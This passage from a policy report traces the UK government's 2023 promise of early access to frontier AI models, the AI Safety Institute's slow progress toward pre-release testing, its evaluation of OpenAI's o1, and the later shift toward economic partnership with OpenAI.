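Sunak announced the access promise on 12 June, in his speech opening London Tech Week. He said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The government would use this access to build better evaluations of the models. Sunak did not say which models he meant, when officials would see them, or what would happen if they found a problem. The phrase "early or priority" also meant that a company could meet the commitment by giving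 priority access to a model it had already released.

In the same speech, Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation as well as its intellectual home. He described the Taskforce's £100 million as AI safety funding and said it was more than any other government had provided. Five days earlier, the government had given the money a broader purpose, to help "build and adopt the next generation of safe AI". The emphasis on safety lasted, and by November officials were describing £100 million over two financial years as the budget of the safety institute that grew out of the Taskforce.

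OpenAI announced the London office on 28 June, and Smith called it a "vote of confidence". The company's announcement mentioned policy makers and safe AI, but not the Taskforce, the summit or the promise its chief executive had made to the government that month.

### Safety, investment and light regulation in one pitch

The government argued that having AI companies' offices in Britain meant the country could help decide how the world handled their technology. The New Statesman reported that at London Tech Week, Sunak highlighted the number of AI companies opening offices in the UK and said this put the country in a good position to create dialogue.

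The press release of 7 June combined the economic and safety arguments. It described the dangers of AI, gave the size of the British AI industry (£3.7 billion and 50,000 jobs), and credited Brexit with allowing the country to act "more quickly and agilely". Palantir, an American data company, used the same release to announce that Britain would be its European headquarters for AI development. Others soon did the same as the government and combined the two arguments. *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, listed the arrival of Palantir, Anthropic and OpenAI together with the access promise as the government's "recent successes".

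Light regulation was the third part of the pitch. The government had proposed in a March 2023 policy paper to leave AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, instead of passing a law like the EU AI Act. Stephenson Harwood suggested that Sunak might be hoping to avoid the kind of departure Altman had raised when he talked about leaving the EU. Viscount Camrose, a technology minister, later conceded to a House of Lords committee that the paper's tone had "stressed innovation perhaps at the expense of safety", according to the UK Parliament transcript.

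The government wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation, but it had no plans to regulate the labs. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, defended this choice before the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December 2023. She said that a law took about a year to pass and that the next models were due within six months. She did not want to "stifle innovation", though she accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate. She offered voluntary testing as an interim measure.

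The offices were weak evidence that the UK was leading on AI safety. Companies open offices to hire people and win customers, and none of the four London jobs OpenAI was advertising in June 2023 was in safety research. The labs' promise of access was better evidence, provided they kept it.

### Whether OpenAI traded access for anything

Sunak announced the access promise 16 days before OpenAI announced the office, and both announcements followed a private meeting between him and Altman. No public document describes a bargain between OpenAI and the government, though the timing could suggest one, perhaps jobs and access in exchange for light regulation.

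The other two labs are evidence against that theory. Google DeepMind made the same promise, but it was founded in London and so had no first office to offer. The government had also settled on light regulation in March, before the Downing Street meeting, so it did not need to trade it with OpenAI. Altman was still praising Poland as a possible site the day before he met Sunak, and he praised France within days of the meeting. He may have been flattering his hosts, but his comments suggest he had not yet promised Britain an office.

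A developer can give officials access to a model over the internet, so testing didn't require a London office either. In May 2024 the government's testers announced they would open an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there and to work more closely with the United States.

A looser connection is quite likely. Ministers had a reason to court OpenAI because they wanted to lead on AI safety. If OpenAI wanted influence over policy, it had a reason to be in London, where the prime minister would speak to it. Altman mentioned policy in explaining the London expansion, and one of the first vacancies was for someone to handle relations with the government. This is some evidence that access to policymakers made London more attractive, but it does not show that OpenAI gave access to its models in exchange.

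### Depending on the companies being tested

A week after Sunak's speech, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) set out the main objection. Working closely with the labs might give Britain an advantage in understanding their systems, but because Britain had no legal framework for AI, the companies could also influence how the government approached the safety of their products. A House of Lords committee later made a similar point and urged the government to "guard against regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Its recommendations, reprinted in the government's response, included stronger governance and transparency in the technology department and its testing institute.

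Matt Clifford, who helped organise the safety summit as Sunak's representative, answered the charge in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) hearing on 8 November. He said the state had to test models itself because private companies don't know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them properly, and because they face commercial pressure to release early. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, he said, but it had no significant competitor then and would find such a delay much harder to accept with the next model.

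Clifford responded to concerns about regulatory capture by arguing that the government was imposing "unusual scrutiny" on a few very large companies and leaving small ones alone. This is a good reply to the objection that big companies welcome rules because their smaller rivals can't afford to follow them, but it does not address the worry that testers who depend on a company's goodwill will hesitate to embarrass it. Clifford was also a technology investor about to return to his firm, so he was not a neutral judge of how close government and industry should be.

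Testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation, because nobody else has the model. A law could make that cooperation compulsory, as existing law does for companies that want to sell medicines. The government's practical argument therefore supports working with OpenAI, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should have been free to refuse.

### What OpenAI agreed to at Bletchley Park

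The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, OpenAI took part in a session on testing with other AI companies and a group of governments that did not include China. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the result a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain had to their models.

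*Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's official statement of what the session agreed, is much more cautious. In it, the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and announced a "shared objective" of supporting public trust. No company commits to handing over a model. Governments accept a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", which for OpenAI's models meant mainly the United States. In a separate summary of the summit, the UK government said the session had agreed to "state-led testing" before release, a phrase that does not appear in the statement.

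Six days later, Clifford told MPs that the agreement was non-binding and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He also disclosed that officials were still negotiating detailed access agreements with the three labs Sunak had named in his June speech. He said these were "very complex documents" because of commercial, security and intellectual property concerns.

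In his evidence, Clifford also gave the clearest early account of what "access" meant. The institute wanted to test each model in the form the public would get. It was not asking for the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to run their own copy. If a company planned to release a model as a chatbot, officials would test it as a chatbot, and if customers could retrain the model on their own data, officials would test that too. The agreements also provided for "logging-free" access, so that a company could not use the testers' questions in a future model, which matters when those questions concern, say, how to plan a biological attack.

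By then the Taskforce had changed its name twice, first to the Frontier AI Taskforce and then, at the summit, to the AI Safety Institute. It could have made little use of the labs' promise in June. Its chair recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* that the technology department had just one AI researcher when he arrived that month. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

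### Slow access in 2024

In February 2024 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, which summarised a Financial Times report. These were reasonable questions that the government could have settled before it announced the promise. Nothing prevented a company from releasing a model that the institute considered dangerous.

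That spring, the press reported that the institute had struggled to get unreleased models from leading developers. In its report *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May, the Commons committee called the reported difficulties "if accurate, a major concern" and asked the government to say which models the institute had tested before release, which it had failed to get, and whether any developer had refused to make changes. The committee also wanted the government to name companies that had refused access, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The MPs had no independent evidence that OpenAI or anyone else had refused.

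The institute's own account, from the same month, was more positive but gave very little detail. It had tested one frontier model, which it did not name, before release, and reported "real engagement" from the leading companies. Its first published results, from April 2024, were for models that were already public. Testing one model before release was a modest result almost a year after Sunak's speech, even for an organisation that had to recruit nearly all its staff in that time.

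Labour won the election that July, and its government replied to the committee on 10 January 2025. According to the law firm Wiggin, the government was still working on access agreements with frontier developers. Another firm, Burges Salmon, noted that many details were commercially sensitive and that the government would not publish them. The committee had asked for the names of any uncooperative companies but did not get them. Without this information, it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI was slow to provide access or the institute was slow to use it.

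### The test of o1

The first detailed public evidence that OpenAI had kept its promise came in December 2024. Before OpenAI released its new model o1 on 5 December, the British institute and its American counterpart tested it for a limited period and shared their findings with the company. They published a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, on 18 December. NIST is the US standards agency that housed the American institute.

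The two institutes tested whether o1 could help with cyberattacks, biological research and software development, and compared it with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The British results were mostly reassuring, in that o1 was no more capable than models people could already use:

| British test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 46% |
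| Software engineering tasks | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning tasks | 57% | 58% |

The Americans used a different set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, of which o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the comparison models. o1 solved three cryptography problems that none of the others could. The British institute did not publish its findings on biology.

These scores may understate what o1 could do. The version the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, and they had to adapt their systems to help it recover from errors. They called the findings preliminary and said they had limited time and resources. Still, two governments had tested a model before OpenAI released it, as Sunak had promised. The test came almost 18 months after his speech, and the institutes did not report that OpenAI had changed anything as a result.

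The institute has since tested many more models, though the public record rarely shows which companies made them. In its first year it tested 16, including one from OpenAI, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. By October 2025 it had tested over 30, both before and after release, in "voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to a written answer to Parliament by the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*. In January 2026 Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to give a "running commentary" when asked whether OpenAI had given access to its latest models before releasing them. In May 2026 a minister said that the institute had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, which could mean full tests or conversations, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

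The promise did help Britain lead in one respect. By November 2025 seven other countries had set up similar institutes, but Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) described only Britain's as having ample resources. The regulation Sunak had talked about was slower to arrive. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark was still promising, in a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the government would introduce an AI law.

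### From safety to growth

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary, told the Commons committee in a letter that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime (Kyle, 2025). On 21 July he and Altman signed a memorandum of understanding, which the government announced in *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*.

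The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding. OpenAI agreed to explore investing in British data centres, to look for uses of its models in public services, and to share more technical information with the AI Security Institute. The government said that OpenAI would also build up its London research and engineering teams "to deliver on the partnership". OpenAI described a weaker connection, saying only that it had confirmed its plans to expand "alongside" the agreement. In 2025 the government publicly linked the office to cooperation on testing, which neither side had done in 2023, but the deal was mostly about growth.

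Neither side's announcement contains the word "safety", partly because the institute had changed its name, and "security" covers some of the same work. But the order of topics had also changed. In May 2023 Sunak and the lab chiefs had met to discuss "safe and responsible" AI, with economic benefits as the reason to get it right. The government's 2025 announcement put investment and regional jobs first. Kyle talked about the NHS, high-paid jobs and growth, and Altman praised Britain's plan to expand the use of AI.

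In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, OpenAI announced its largest British investment plan, Stargate UK, a data centre project with sites in north-east England. It paused the project in April 2026, blaming energy costs and regulation, and said it would wait for the "right conditions", Newswav reported. OpenAI may have meant planning or energy rules, since Britain still had no general AI law. In July the Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). An earlier investigation had found that the site meant for a supercomputer was a scaffolding yard.

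Less than a week after pausing Stargate UK, OpenAI announced its permanent office in King's Cross and described it as a "long-term commitment to the UK".
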